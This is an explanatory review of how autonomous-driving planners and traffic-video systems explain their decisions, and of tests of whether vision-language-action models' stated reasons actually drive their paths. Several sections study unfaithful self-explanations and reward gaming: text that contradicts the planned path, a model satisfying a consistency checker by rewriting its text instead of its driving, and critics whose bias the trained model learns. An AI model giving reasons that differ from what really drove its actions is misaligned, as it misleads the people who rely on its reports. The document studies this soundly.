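Agents Lab's *Cars that Explain* recommends avoiding surrogates and building explanations on models that people can inspect directly. One example it gives, GRIT, uses decision trees to recognise where other drivers are heading. Because the tree is the model itself, it cannot diverge from the model as a surrogate could, and engineers can prove properties of its decisions. But a readable tree needs readable inputs, such as the positions and speeds of other cars, and a neural network usually has to produce these from camera images.

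### Simulating the alternatives

When a planner is too complicated to read, one can instead run it many times in slightly different situations. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of this approach called CEMA. When a passenger asks about an action, CEMA goes back to a moment before the action and simulates many ways the traffic could have developed from there. It records whether the car takes the same action in each simulation, then looks for differences between the simulations where it does and those where it doesn't.

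Suppose CEMA runs 100 simulations of the car at the green light. The pedestrian steps onto the crossing in 60 of them, and the car waits in 57 of those. In the other 40 she stays on the pavement, and the car waits in only 8. Her crossing raises the share of simulations in which the car waits from 20% to 95%, so CEMA would rank it as an important cause. To compare many possible causes at once, CEMA trains a simple classifier to predict the action from them and compares the weights the classifier gives them.

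CEMA also explains what the car was trying to achieve. For each goal $i$, such as a short journey or no collisions, it compares the average reward $r_i$ with and without the action:

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}[r_i \mid \text{action}] - \mathbb{E}[r_i \mid \text{no action}].$$

In one of Gyevnar and colleagues' examples, a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, and CEMA answers that changing lanes would shorten the journey. When she asks why it was faster, CEMA says that the car ahead was slower and was braking. She can also ask why the car did *not* do something. Explanations of this type gave the best quiz results in Omeiza's online study.

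In simulated driving scenarios, CEMA identified causes that matched experts' explanations, even with many other vehicles present. It still worked with fewer simulations and a less accurate model of the traffic. On average, people rated its explanations at least as highly as good explanations written by other people. These results are the best evidence in this section that a method can find the causes of a planner's choices and explain them in plain words.

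CEMA could still pick the wrong cause when two possible causes occur together in every simulation. If the van ahead brakes whenever the pedestrian crosses, for example, their correlation with the car's waiting can't show which one the planner responded to. To separate them, CEMA would need some simulations in which the van brakes and the pedestrian stays on the pavement. The planner in the evaluation also had complete information about the positions and movements of everyone nearby, though not about their goals, so the results don't show whether CEMA can explain a decision that resulted from a perception error, as in Tempe.

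### A learned planner with rules behind it

*D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner from AITHENA, an EU-funded project on explainable AI for automated vehicles. A neural network generates a trajectory, and a rule-based program then checks and adjusts it, for example so that the car can physically follow it. The network also produces attention maps of its inputs.

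An earlier version drove poorly when it had to control the car itself, because it had been trained only on recorded driving. The developers added information about the car's own motion to the inputs, and the new version followed its planned path steadily in simulation.

On a left turn, however, the simulated car left the boundaries of its route. The network had learned this from the simulator's built-in driver, which cut across the boundaries in the training data. The rules did not stop it because they did not include the boundaries. Aranjuelo and colleagues expect that adding them would prevent this, but acknowledge that the planner still gives no explicit reason for its decisions. The rules can explain why the program changed a trajectory, but not why the network proposed it.

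The missing boundary rule is a practical example of the problem Gilpin and Ilievski illustrate with their geese, that no set of rules covers every situation. Gilpin has experimented with adding rules automatically, using a small robot car that drove past traffic cones and turned repeated errors in its log into new rules. This helps only after the same error has happened more than once.

Gilpin and Ilievski suggest loosening the rules and using them only when the neural network is uncertain or the situation is outside its scope. That would stop incomplete rules from interfering with ordinary driving. But a network can be confident even when it is wrong, so the car also needs an independent way to recognise an unfamiliar situation.

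Another part of AITHENA tried to provide one. Its developers described each scene in a knowledge graph, a network of named things and the relations between them, and searched it for eight patterns, such as "approaching a pedestrian crossing" or "driving in a roundabout". They then estimated how far they could rely on a trajectory planner in scene $s$:

$$\text{Competence}(s) = \text{Coverage}(s) \times \big(1 - \text{Complexity}(s)\big).$$

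Coverage measures how well the training data represents the patterns in the scene. If coverage is 0.8 and complexity is 0.5, competence is 0.4. An engineer can explain a low competence score by checking whether the scene was rare, complicated or both.

The developers tested the measure on a planner trained on driving in Singapore, which had to predict trajectories in Boston. Its predictions were slightly better where competence was higher, but the correlation with large errors was only −0.10, so competence accounted for about 1% of the variation in them. None of the eight patterns captures the fact that people drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, and important omissions like this may be one reason the correlation was so weak.

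## When a car states its reasons in words, are they its real reasons?

A rule-based planner can report the rule it applied, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such rule and learns to write reasons from examples. It therefore matters who wrote the examples and what those people knew.

### Captions by people who were not driving

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues published BDD-X, an early collection of driving explanations, with *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). Online workers watched recordings of people driving and explained the drivers' actions in free text. According to *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), BDD-X contains 26,228 of these annotations on about 77 hours of single-camera video.

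Like the labels in BDD-OIA, these captions record what looks sensible to an onlooker. If the driver at the green light had actually stopped for the van ahead, a worker who saw the pedestrian could not have known.

Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA found further faults in driving datasets when they developed Alpamayo-R1, a VLA that writes a short reason before it plans a path (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025). Some captions, such as advice to be cautious, are too vague to match any particular action. Others mention sunny weather or a wide road, which had no effect on what the driver did. The most serious fault is that some captions refer to events after the decision, because the annotator had watched the whole clip. A model that learns from these will give reasons based on events it could not have observed.

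NVIDIA's own dataset, Chain of Causation, contains 700,000 video segments and has stricter rules. For a sudden change, such as braking, the label applies to a moment about half a second before the car reacts. A human annotator first watches only the two seconds before that moment and marks everything that might matter. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and picks the driver's decisions from a fixed list, at most one about speed and one about direction. The written reason for a decision may include only things marked in the first step, the route and traffic rules.

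Another rule is to label the immediate cause. If a car is waiting behind another car at a red light, the label should name the car ahead, not the light. Under this rule, the right label for the car at the green light would depend on whether the van was between that car and the crossing.

People checked only about a tenth of the data. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote the other labels from the video and the car's recorded movements. GPT-5 also judged the quality of the labels using true-or-false questions, and agreed with human judges 92% of the time. It rated the structured labels far higher than free-form ones on cause and effect.

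These rules exclude hindsight and irrelevant scenery. The result is still an outsider's reconstruction of why a human driver acted, and the network that learns from it may decide differently.

### How Alpamayo-R1 learns to write reasons

NVIDIA trained the model in three stages. In the first, a model that already handled images and text learned to output driving paths of 64 points, each with an acceleration and a curvature. A second network, the action expert, learned to produce smooth paths quickly from the first network's internal numbers.

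In the second stage, the model imitated the Chain of Causation data. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{reason}, a \mid o)\big],$$

where $o$ stands for the camera images and the car's recent motion, $a$ is the human driver's path, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the reason and the path together. The model can do well on this measure without using the reason to choose the path. It can work out both from the images, because the action expert receives the images and motion as well as the text. NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that after this stage the text and the path sometimes contradict each other.

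The third stage was reinforcement learning with three rewards. A large language model graded the reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. A simple program rewarded agreement between text and path. It translated the path into basic actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracted the intended behaviour from the text, and gave

$$r_{\text{consistency}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if speed and steering both match} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

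The last reward was for the path itself, which had to stay close to the human driver's and avoid collisions and jerky movements. NVIDIA added the rewards one at a time to a small version of the model, with these results:

| Training | Grade for the text | Agreement of text and path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With the reward for good text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
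| With the reward for agreement as well | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With the reward for safe paths as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

The second row shows the risk of judging a driving model by how well it explains itself. Rewarding good text raised the explanations' grade by almost half, but the explanations matched the driving less often than before.

The agreement reward corrected this, but a model can earn that reward either by changing the path to fit the text or by changing the text to fit a path it would have chosen anyway. The words influence the driving only in the first case. The score in the table also appears to use the same kind of matching as the reward, so it may partly measure how well the model learned to satisfy the matching program.

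Learning to write reasons improved the paths. On difficult scenes, a model trained on both reasons and paths had an error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for one trained only on paths. The researchers counted only the best of six proposed paths. This result doesn't show that the car needs the text while driving. Training on the written reasons may have made the network better at detecting relevant objects, which would improve its paths even if they didn't depend on the sentences it writes.

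### Asking the person who drove

Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues tried to get closer to the real reasons by asking the drivers. Thirty-five experienced drivers, five of them driving instructors, each drove a set route in Brisbane for about 40 minutes. After a manoeuvre, a researcher in the front passenger seat asked for an explanation if it was safe to talk. If it was not, or if the answer was too short, the driver watched a 15-second replay after the drive and then explained what they had done and why, what they had perceived, and what could have happened otherwise.

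The resulting dataset, NARRATE, covers 2,050 events. The median explanation was 13 words long in the car and 19 words afterwards. About 9% of the events concern something the driver did not do, such as stopping or changing lanes, which an onlooker could easily miss.

In a study by Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues, drivers often explained an action by what they expected to happen next, for instance that a car close behind might not stop in time. An onlooker can see the car behind but has to guess what the driver expected. The researchers found such expectations in about 70% of the explanations, but that figure depends heavily on one annotator, who labelled most of the data alone. On a shared sample, two annotators found expectations in 72% and 60% of the explanations, while a third found them in only 13%.

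Drivers know things that no camera records, such as their plan to turn. But their accounts can be wrong, as the supervising driver's was after the Tempe crash, and drivers who watch a replay may give reasons they did not have at the time. Even an honest and accurate driver explains only their own decision. A car that learned from NARRATE might explain itself more like an experienced driver, while its network still chose the path in some other way. Better examples therefore can't show whether the car's stated reasons are its real ones, so researchers have to test the finished model.

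### Measuring how far a path moves

Most of these tests change something and compare the path that a model plans before and after. If a path has $H$ points $w_1, \dots, w_H$ and the changed path has points $w'_1, \dots, w'_H$, the average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \lVert w_i - w'_i \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert w_H - w'_H \rVert.$$

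If the matching points of two four-point paths are 0, 1, 2 and 5 metres apart, the ADE is 2 metres and the FDE is 5. Engineers normally compare a model's path with a human driver's, as in the table above, so a large value means a large error. When both paths come from the same model, it means only that the change had a large effect, which may have made the path better or worse.

### Taking the text away

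If a car's stated reasons guide its driving, removing them should make it drive worse. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 driving situations from real recordings. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons, with access to accurate data about the scene and to the path the human driver went on to take. The researchers then trained several copies of the same model, each with different information, and tested them on 14 types of traffic situation.

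The table gives their scores out of 100 for the next three seconds of driving. In the first test the model only predicted a path for a recorded situation, and in the second it controlled a simulated car.

| What the model had | Recorded situations | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, and it wrote reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Everything, but it wrote no reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images, and it wrote no reasons | 92.92 | 92.54 |
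| Images and written reasons, but no motion or navigation data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasons, or both the reasons and the images, made no real difference. But removing the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal made the model much worse. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasons are a by-product of training and do not guide the planning.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The models with and without reasons are different models, so the comparison shows that a model can score well without writing reasons, but a model that does write them might still use them. A model that can't see anything also scores excellently, which casts doubt on the test. Most cars carry on much as before over three seconds, so their speed and recent positions are nearly enough to predict where they will go. If seeing pedestrians and traffic lights doesn't improve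 the score, writing reasons about them can hardly improve it. The result in the last row is also unsurprising, because a sentence about a pedestrian can't replace information about the car's speed.

Two other experiments in the study give more direct evidence because each changed the inputs to a single trained model. In one, Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from a different scene and let the model continue from there. Its score on recorded situations barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.39. But they did not report the car's paths, which can change considerably without lowering the score.

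In the other experiment, they mirrored the car's past sideways movements, so that a car that had been drifting left seemed to have been drifting right, but they left the images unchanged. In every output they inspected, the text gave reasons for the correct direction, based on the images, while the path went the other way, based on the false history. This is clear evidence that the text and the path can come from different inputs. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary driving, when the images and the history agree.

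### Changing what the text means

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, measured how much the path itself depends on the words. They tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. According to the paper, the public version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation, so the results for it do not test NVIDIA's agreement reward. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same design but was also trained with reinforcement learning.

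The researchers let each model write its reasons, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version. The images and the car's motion stayed the same. They made five kinds of edit:

- They deleted the text.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.
- They substituted a decision from another scene.
- They had a language model rewrite the decision so that it was wrong, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right".
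- They negated the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian became driving on because the way was clear.

A network may react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a).$$

Here $a$ is the path from the original text, $a_T$ is the path from the edited text, and $D$ is the displacement between two paths. If a wrong decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a harmless paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the difference of 0.6 metres is the effect of the meaning.

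It is hard to say whether 0.6 metres is a lot, so they compared each effect with what happened when they blanked the model's cameras. The largest effect of a change in meaning was in Alpamayo-1.5, where a rewritten decision moved the path by an average of 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres:

$$\frac{0.639}{3.28} \approx 0.195 = 19.5\%.$$

Giving the model the wrong decision therefore moved its path about a fifth as far as blinding it did. The next table shows this ratio as a percentage for each model and edit, calculated from the study's averages. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are the two sets of driving scenes.

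| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

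Losing their text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than having its meaning changed. AutoVLA's path moved more when the researchers replaced its reasons with filler than when they gave it the wrong decision. Both models seem to depend on having some text in the usual place, but rather little on what it says. ORION's design may be part of the reason, because its planner receives an internal summary instead of the words themselves.

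Alpamayo-1.5 did the opposite. Deleting its text affected the path barely more than paraphrasing it, but all three changes of meaning moved the path. The model can evidently plan a path without the text, but wrong text partly diverts it. This resembles the car that would have waited for either the pedestrian or the van. If the images and the text support the same path, removing the text changes nothing, even though the text has some influence.

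The difference between the two Alpamayo models suggests that reinforcement learning made the words matter more. A decision from another scene had an effect of 2.2% before reinforcement learning and 14.5% after.

### Is a fifth a small effect?

Manalu and colleagues regard 19.5% as weak. Blanked cameras are a strange yardstick, though, because a driving model has probably never met a completely blank scene in training and may react to it erratically. A better comparison would be with the path of a car that fully obeyed the edited text. At 10 m/s, a car that drives on covers 60 metres in six seconds. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² stops after

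$$\frac{10^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 17 \text{ metres},$$

so the two endpoints are 43 metres apart. Negating the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint by an average of only 1.97 metres more than a paraphrase did. That does look like very little obedience. But not every decision is about stopping, and a car that obeyed a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" would move by only a metre or two. The average could also hide a few scenes where the car obeyed completely and many where it did not react. Separate results for each type of manoeuvre would be more informative than one average.

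It is also not always desirable for a car to follow the text. If the text is edited to say that the way is clear when a pedestrian is on the crossing, a car that follows it will hit her. A model that prioritizes its cameras is safer, even though it scores worse on this test. Engineers who want to steer the car with words also have to consider what will happen when the words are wrong.

An explanation can also be true without influencing the car's path. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian and explains why afterwards gives the real reason, even though the explanation did not cause the braking. Editing the text shows whether it influences the path, but testing whether it names the right cause requires changing the pedestrian in the scene and checking whether the car responds differently.

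### Erasing the object that the text names

Manalu and colleagues did this too, with AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They looked for scenes where the model gave a single removable object, such as a stopped truck, as its reason. Software located the object in every camera frame, people corrected its outline, and an image-editing model painted in the background. They discarded scenes where traces of the object remained, such as the red glare of a removed car's tail lights. This left 104 cases for AutoVLA, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 157 for Alpamayo-1.5. Each model then wrote new text and planned a new path.

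The new text no longer mentioned the missing object as present or relevant, which means that the models' stated reasons respond to the images and are not stock phrases. The planned paths were less reassuring. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, its stated plan was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned path was nearly the same. If the truck had been the real reason, one would expect the path to change when the truck disappeared.

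Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but do not count them, so their study does not show how often removing the stated cause changed the path as it should.

### Does the car go where the text says?

In a simpler check that needs no editing, Manalu and colleagues took every scene where a model's text committed it to going left or right and compared that direction with the side where the planned path ended.

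| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The Alpamayo models did no better than a coin toss. On the face of it, their statements about direction are worthless.

The endpoint may not be a fair test for them, however. Alpamayo's texts often concern a nudge, which NVIDIA's labelling rules define as a temporary move to one side to leave more room around an obstacle. If the car nudges right around a parked truck and returns to the middle of its lane within six seconds, the endpoint contains no trace of the nudge. What remains is the shape of the road, because *Alpamayo-R1* defines the path relative to the car's position and heading at the start. On a bend with radius $R$, a car that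 travels a distance $s$ along its lane ends up to the side by about

$$y \approx \frac{s^2}{2R}.$$

After 60 metres on a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car is 3.6 metres to the left of its original straight line. If it wrote that it would nudge to the right and correctly moved half a metre that way during the bend, it would still count as having contradicted itself. If bends to the left and right are equally common, even a model that always did what it wrote would score about 50% on nudges of this kind.

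The typical endpoints are consistent with this explanation. For AutoVLA on the DriveLM scenes, the median endpoints of paths described as going left and going right were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests real turns. For Alpamayo-1.5 they were only 0.01 metres apart. This could mean that the nudges were over by the end of the path, or that the words had nothing to do with the path. Testers could distinguish the two by measuring the car's greatest distance from the middle of its lane during the manoeuvre, or by comparing only full turns and lane changes. Until someone does this, the 46% is not good evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 misdescribes its own driving. The truck example is better evidence, but it is a single case.

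AutoVLA's high score is also less impressive than it looks. Its path nearly always goes in the stated direction, but giving it the wrong decision moved the path only 8 to 10% as far as blanking the cameras did. Something else probably determines both the stated direction and the path. For example, if AutoVLA's driving instruction is to turn left, it can write "left" and plan a left turn without basing either on the other.

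### Reasons that help and reasons that are faithful

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University and NVIDIA, calls reasoning functional, or helpful, if it improves the driving, whether or not it is faithful. For example, writing gives a network more computation before it outputs a path, and this might improve the path whatever the words mean. AutoVLA's behavior would fit that explanation, because it is sensitive to missing text but responds only weakly to what the text says.

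Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning to see whether better driving and better reasons go together. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether each reason fitted the image. Sideways errors in the path fell most reliably where the newer version also gave the better reason. But the path often improved where the reasons were unchanged or worse, including cases where neither reason fitted the scene.

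The researchers call the connection inconclusive, which seems right for 200 scenes divided into several small groups. The annotator could judge only whether a reason fitted the picture, and a reason that fits may not be why the car acted as it did.

### A critic that rewards consistency

Foutter and colleagues then tried to train a model to give more faithful reasons. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification for what it is about to do, and a short decision such as "yield" or "lane keeping", and then plans a path. They check five links in this chain:

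1. The description fits the scene.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The decision follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the decision.
5. The path also fits the justification.

If $R_k$ is 1 when link $k$ holds and 0 when it does not, the whole chain is consistent only if

$$\mathcal{F} = R_1 R_2 R_3 R_4 R_5 = 1.$$

This is stricter than NVIDIA's agreement reward, which compares only the intended behaviour with the path. A model could earn that reward by writing "yield" and slowing down, even if its justification mentioned a pedestrian who was not there.

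Checking every link by hand would take too long, so the researchers trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to do it. Pinocchio learned from labels produced by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 test cases, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95% of judgements, depending on the link. During reinforcement learning, the driving model earned more reward for accurate paths, for keeping to the required format, and when Pinocchio rated each link likely to hold.

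The model was trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Its complete chain was consistent in 61.4% of cases, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for matching expert explanations and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate paths. The paper reports these differences as gains of 4% and 18%, but they are percentage points. The first model's average path error was about 4% larger than that of the model rewarded only for accurate paths.

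Even after this training, nearly four chains in ten contained an inconsistency. The 61.4% score may also be too high, because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final test. If Gemini tends to mark a certain kind of bad reason as good, Pinocchio will have learned to do the same, the driving model will have learned to produce such reasons, and the final score will not reveal the problem. The human check makes a large error of this kind unlikely, but it covered only 100 cases. Having people score a sample of the final model's output would be a better test.

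The abstract also reports that the new model responded to rare hazards 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo. Gemini added dangers such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 scenes, then judged the models' responses. The 1.6 figure compares how often each model gave both the right reason and the right driving response to it. The new model did so in five scenes and Alpamayo in about three, a difference far too small to support a claim about safety.

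The new model's path responded properly to the hazard in 21 of the 66 scenes, but only five scenes met the combined measure. So in most of the scenes where the path was right, the text did not correctly explain why, even though the researchers had trained this model for consistency. The painted hazards may have been unusually hard to describe, because the model had never seen generated images in training.

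### Why consistent text can still be unfaithful

Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary for the kind of faithfulness they define. If each step in the chain produces the next, a perfect judge will find that each step fits the one before. An inconsistent chain is therefore a sign that something other than the stated reasoning affected the path. For example, if the text reads "yield to the pedestrian" and the car speeds up, the stated reason can't have produced the path.

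Even when all five links hold, the stated reason may not be the real one. At the green light, a model might describe a pedestrian on the crossing, give her as the reason to wait, write "yield", and plan a path that keeps the car still. The links would hold even if the network had actually stopped for the van and then written the most natural explanation for a car waiting at a crossing.

To rule this out, one has to change the stated decision and check whether the path changes with it. Under Foutter and colleagues' definition, if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the images must have no other route through the model to restore the original path. This is probably too strict for a real car. The words "yield to the pedestrian" do not give the pedestrian's exact position or the distance to the crossing, so the planner needs the images to work out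 where to stop. A more sensible requirement would be that the text determines the type of manoeuvre and the images determine its exact shape, with a separate safety check that can overrule both.

Foutter and colleagues reward consistency because they consider it generally impractical to optimise such interventions directly. Manalu and colleagues' edits show that the interventions are still practical as a test. Applying the same edits to a model before and after training with Pinocchio would show whether the critic had given the words more influence over the car or had only taught the model to write text that fits what it was going to do anyway.

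## Which explanations have been tried in traffic monitoring?

Testers can compare a driving model's stated reason with the path it plans, but a roadside camera system plans no path. To judge an explanation such as "the car is waiting for pedestrians", testers can instead check whether it is true and whether the system would have produced a different one if the crossing had been empty.

For traffic video, researchers have mostly tried to explain events on the road, such as why two cars collided. For congestion forecasts, crash-risk scores and signal timings, they more often try to explain the software's output.

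### Six kinds of question about a video

*SUTD-TrafficQA* (Xu, Huang and Liu, 2021) collected 10,080 traffic videos and 62,535 questions about them. In one clip, a white car that missed its motorway exit changes lanes illegally to reach it. A blue truck brakes suddenly to avoid the car, and a crash follows. The dataset, usually called TrafficQA, has six kinds of question, which could be applied to this clip as follows.

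| Kind | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Basic understanding | What types of vehicle are in the video? |
| Attribution | What caused the crash? |
| Event forecasting | What will happen after the white car changes lanes? |
| Reverse reasoning | What happened before the clip began? |
| Counterfactual inference | What if the white car had driven past the exit? |
| Introspection | What could its driver have done to prevent the crash? |

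In the main test, a model chooses one of four answers. The best model in 2021 was right 37.05% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 95.43% for three volunteers who had not seen the videos before. Models that received only the text of the questions and answers did little better than guessing, so the wording contained few clues to the correct answers.

More than nine thousand of the clips came from video-sharing sites, and the rest came from volunteers' hand-held cameras and car-mounted recorders. The collection mixes surveillance, in-car and hand-held views, so an overall score doesn't show how well a model would do with a fixed camera. Dramatic clips are also a poor sample of what an operator sees, which is mostly ordinary traffic.

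### What commonsense and driving manuals add

The example of the car at the green light comes from Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to know what kind of knowledge helps a language model to reason about traffic. They avoided the difficulty of interpreting video by testing the models on text alone, with three sets of multiple-choice questions:

- BDD-QA has 255 test questions about what a car will do in a given situation. They come from the captions in BDD-X, so the original videos show the driver's view.
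- TV-QA has 434 questions about 111 TrafficQA clips. Online workers described each clip in writing, and the models read the descriptions.
- HDT-QA has 500 test questions from American driving tests and involves no camera at all.

*Utilizing Background Knowledge for Robust Reasoning over Traffic Situations* (2022), which introduced BDD-QA and HDT-QA, also counts reasons as answers, for example that a car accelerated because the light turned green.

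Zhang and colleagues added commonsense knowledge by training models on questions generated from a knowledge graph of everyday facts. They added traffic knowledge by searching the driving manuals of US states for a relevant passage and placing it before the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of their models. RoBERTa and T5 are language models that predate ChatGPT.

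| Model | BDD-QA | TV-QA | HDT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 37.3 | 26.8 |
| RoBERTa | 30.9 | 41.2 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa with commonsense | 44.3 | 46.5 | 35.2 |
| T5 trained on general questions | 47.1 | 46.8 | 41.4 |
| The same T5 with driving manuals | 53.7 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| RoBERTa trained on similar traffic questions | 89.4 | – | 82.2 |
| People | 95.0 | 100 | – |

Commonsense knowledge helped RoBERTa most with predicting what a car would do, and hardly at all with the driving tests. The manuals improved T5's results on both tasks but seemed to hurt it on TV-QA, though that drop is about ten questions and could be chance. A version of T5 with commonsense knowledge had the best result on TV-QA, 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues kept only TV-QA questions that most of their annotators had answered correctly, so the perfect human score is not a real measurement.

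Gilpin and Ilievski conclude from this study that commonsense matters most for complex tasks such as introspection, but the detailed results do not support this. Plain RoBERTa answered 57.1% of the introspection questions correctly, more than any model with added knowledge. The commonsense version of RoBERTa came closest, with 53.5%.

The manuals also helped little on the few dozen BDD-QA questions where the right answer was to stop. They raised T5's score from 15.3% to 20.5%, which is still worse than guessing, while T5 with commonsense scored 51.2%. A system built on the manuals alone might therefore have been a poor choice for explaining why a car waits at a green light. Newer language models would probably do better on all three tests, but a correct answer wouldn't show that a model had used the relevant fact or passage.

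### Newer models for incident video

Later systems work from the video itself. *Traffic-Domain Video Question Answering with Automatic Captioning* (2023) turned video annotations into a knowledge graph, which can supply facts for captions. According to a review, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), training the video-language model VIOLET on captioned videos significantly raised its TrafficQA score. The review also describes a model that sorts questions by type and uses a small database of traffic rules and events.

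In *Traffic-MLLM*, Xiu, Lu and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen3-VL, a general model for images and text, on TrafficQA and other traffic questions. They gave extra weight to cases unfamiliar to the model. The table shows the percentage of correct TrafficQA answers before and after this training.

| Kind of question | Qwen3-VL | Traffic-MLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Basic understanding | 48.3 | 48.7 |
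| Attribution | 44.8 | 53.2 |
| Event forecasting | 41.9 | 50.2 |
| Reverse reasoning | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| Counterfactual inference | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Introspection | 22.6 | 41.1 |
| All | 46.0 | 50.8 |

When asked for the cause of a crash and given four options, this model chooses the wrong one almost half the time. In a separate comparison by Xiu and colleagues, ordinary training on the traffic cases contributed 2.3 points of the overall gain, and the remaining steps, including the extra weight for unfamiliar cases, contributed 1.6.

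Oddly, training greatly improved Traffic-MLLM's answers about causes and prevention but not those about what is in the picture. It may have become better at reasoning from what it detects. It may also have learned which causes are common in this dataset, since it trained on the same kinds of question. Xiu and colleagues could test this by running the model without the video. The text-only models of 2021 scored close to chance, but they were far weaker. Traffic-MLLM receives at most four frames per clip, although TrafficQA clips last up to 70 seconds, so it could easily miss the moment when a driver brakes.

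### Taking the accident out of the video

In *CCTVBench*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on the accident in the video. ("CCTV" here stands for "Contrastive Consistency Traffic VideoQA", not closed-circuit television.) They took 305 accident clips from traffic and driving datasets and used a video-generating model to make a version of each without the accident. GPT-5 then wrote pairs of yes-or-no questions, one about what really happened and one about a plausible alternative, and people checked the results.

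Let $v^+$ be the real clip and $v^-$ the edited one, and let $q^+$ be the true description and $q^-$ the false one. A model passes only if it gives all four correct answers:

| | $q^+$ | $q^-$ |
|---|---|---|
| $v^+$ | Yes | No |
| $v^-$ | No | No |

A model that is right 80% of the time on each question, independently, would pass only

$$0.8^4 \approx 41\%$$

of these tests. Some gap between ordinary accuracy and the stricter score is therefore inevitable. Zhou and colleagues found a large one in all kinds of models, and traced much of it to a specific weakness. When the accident was gone, the models often failed to reject both descriptions. In a traffic centre, this kind of error would be a false report of a crash.

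Artificial-looking edits probably did not cause the models' failures, because a simple classifier could tell the edited videos from real ones only 53.6% of the time. The commercial models tested were smaller ones, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer or larger models may do better.

Zhou and colleagues also improved the answers by comparing the two clips. If $z$ is the model's score for a possible next word, they calculated

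$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{real}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{edited}},$$

which favours words that fit the real clip better than the edited one. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A traffic centre could not easily use this method, because it has no accident-free version of its live video. To make one, somebody would first have to identify the accident.

### Reports for motorway operators

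Camera networks produce a lot of video that traffic authorities hardly use, according to *Structured Prompting and Multi-Agent Knowledge Distillation for Traffic Video Interpretation* (2025). *ExpressMind* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a model meant to turn such video into incident reports and recommended responses for motorway operators. The model can look up current traffic conditions and earlier incident reports, and it writes its response in four stages: perception, analysis, decision and reflection. One of the researchers works for a Chinese motorway company.

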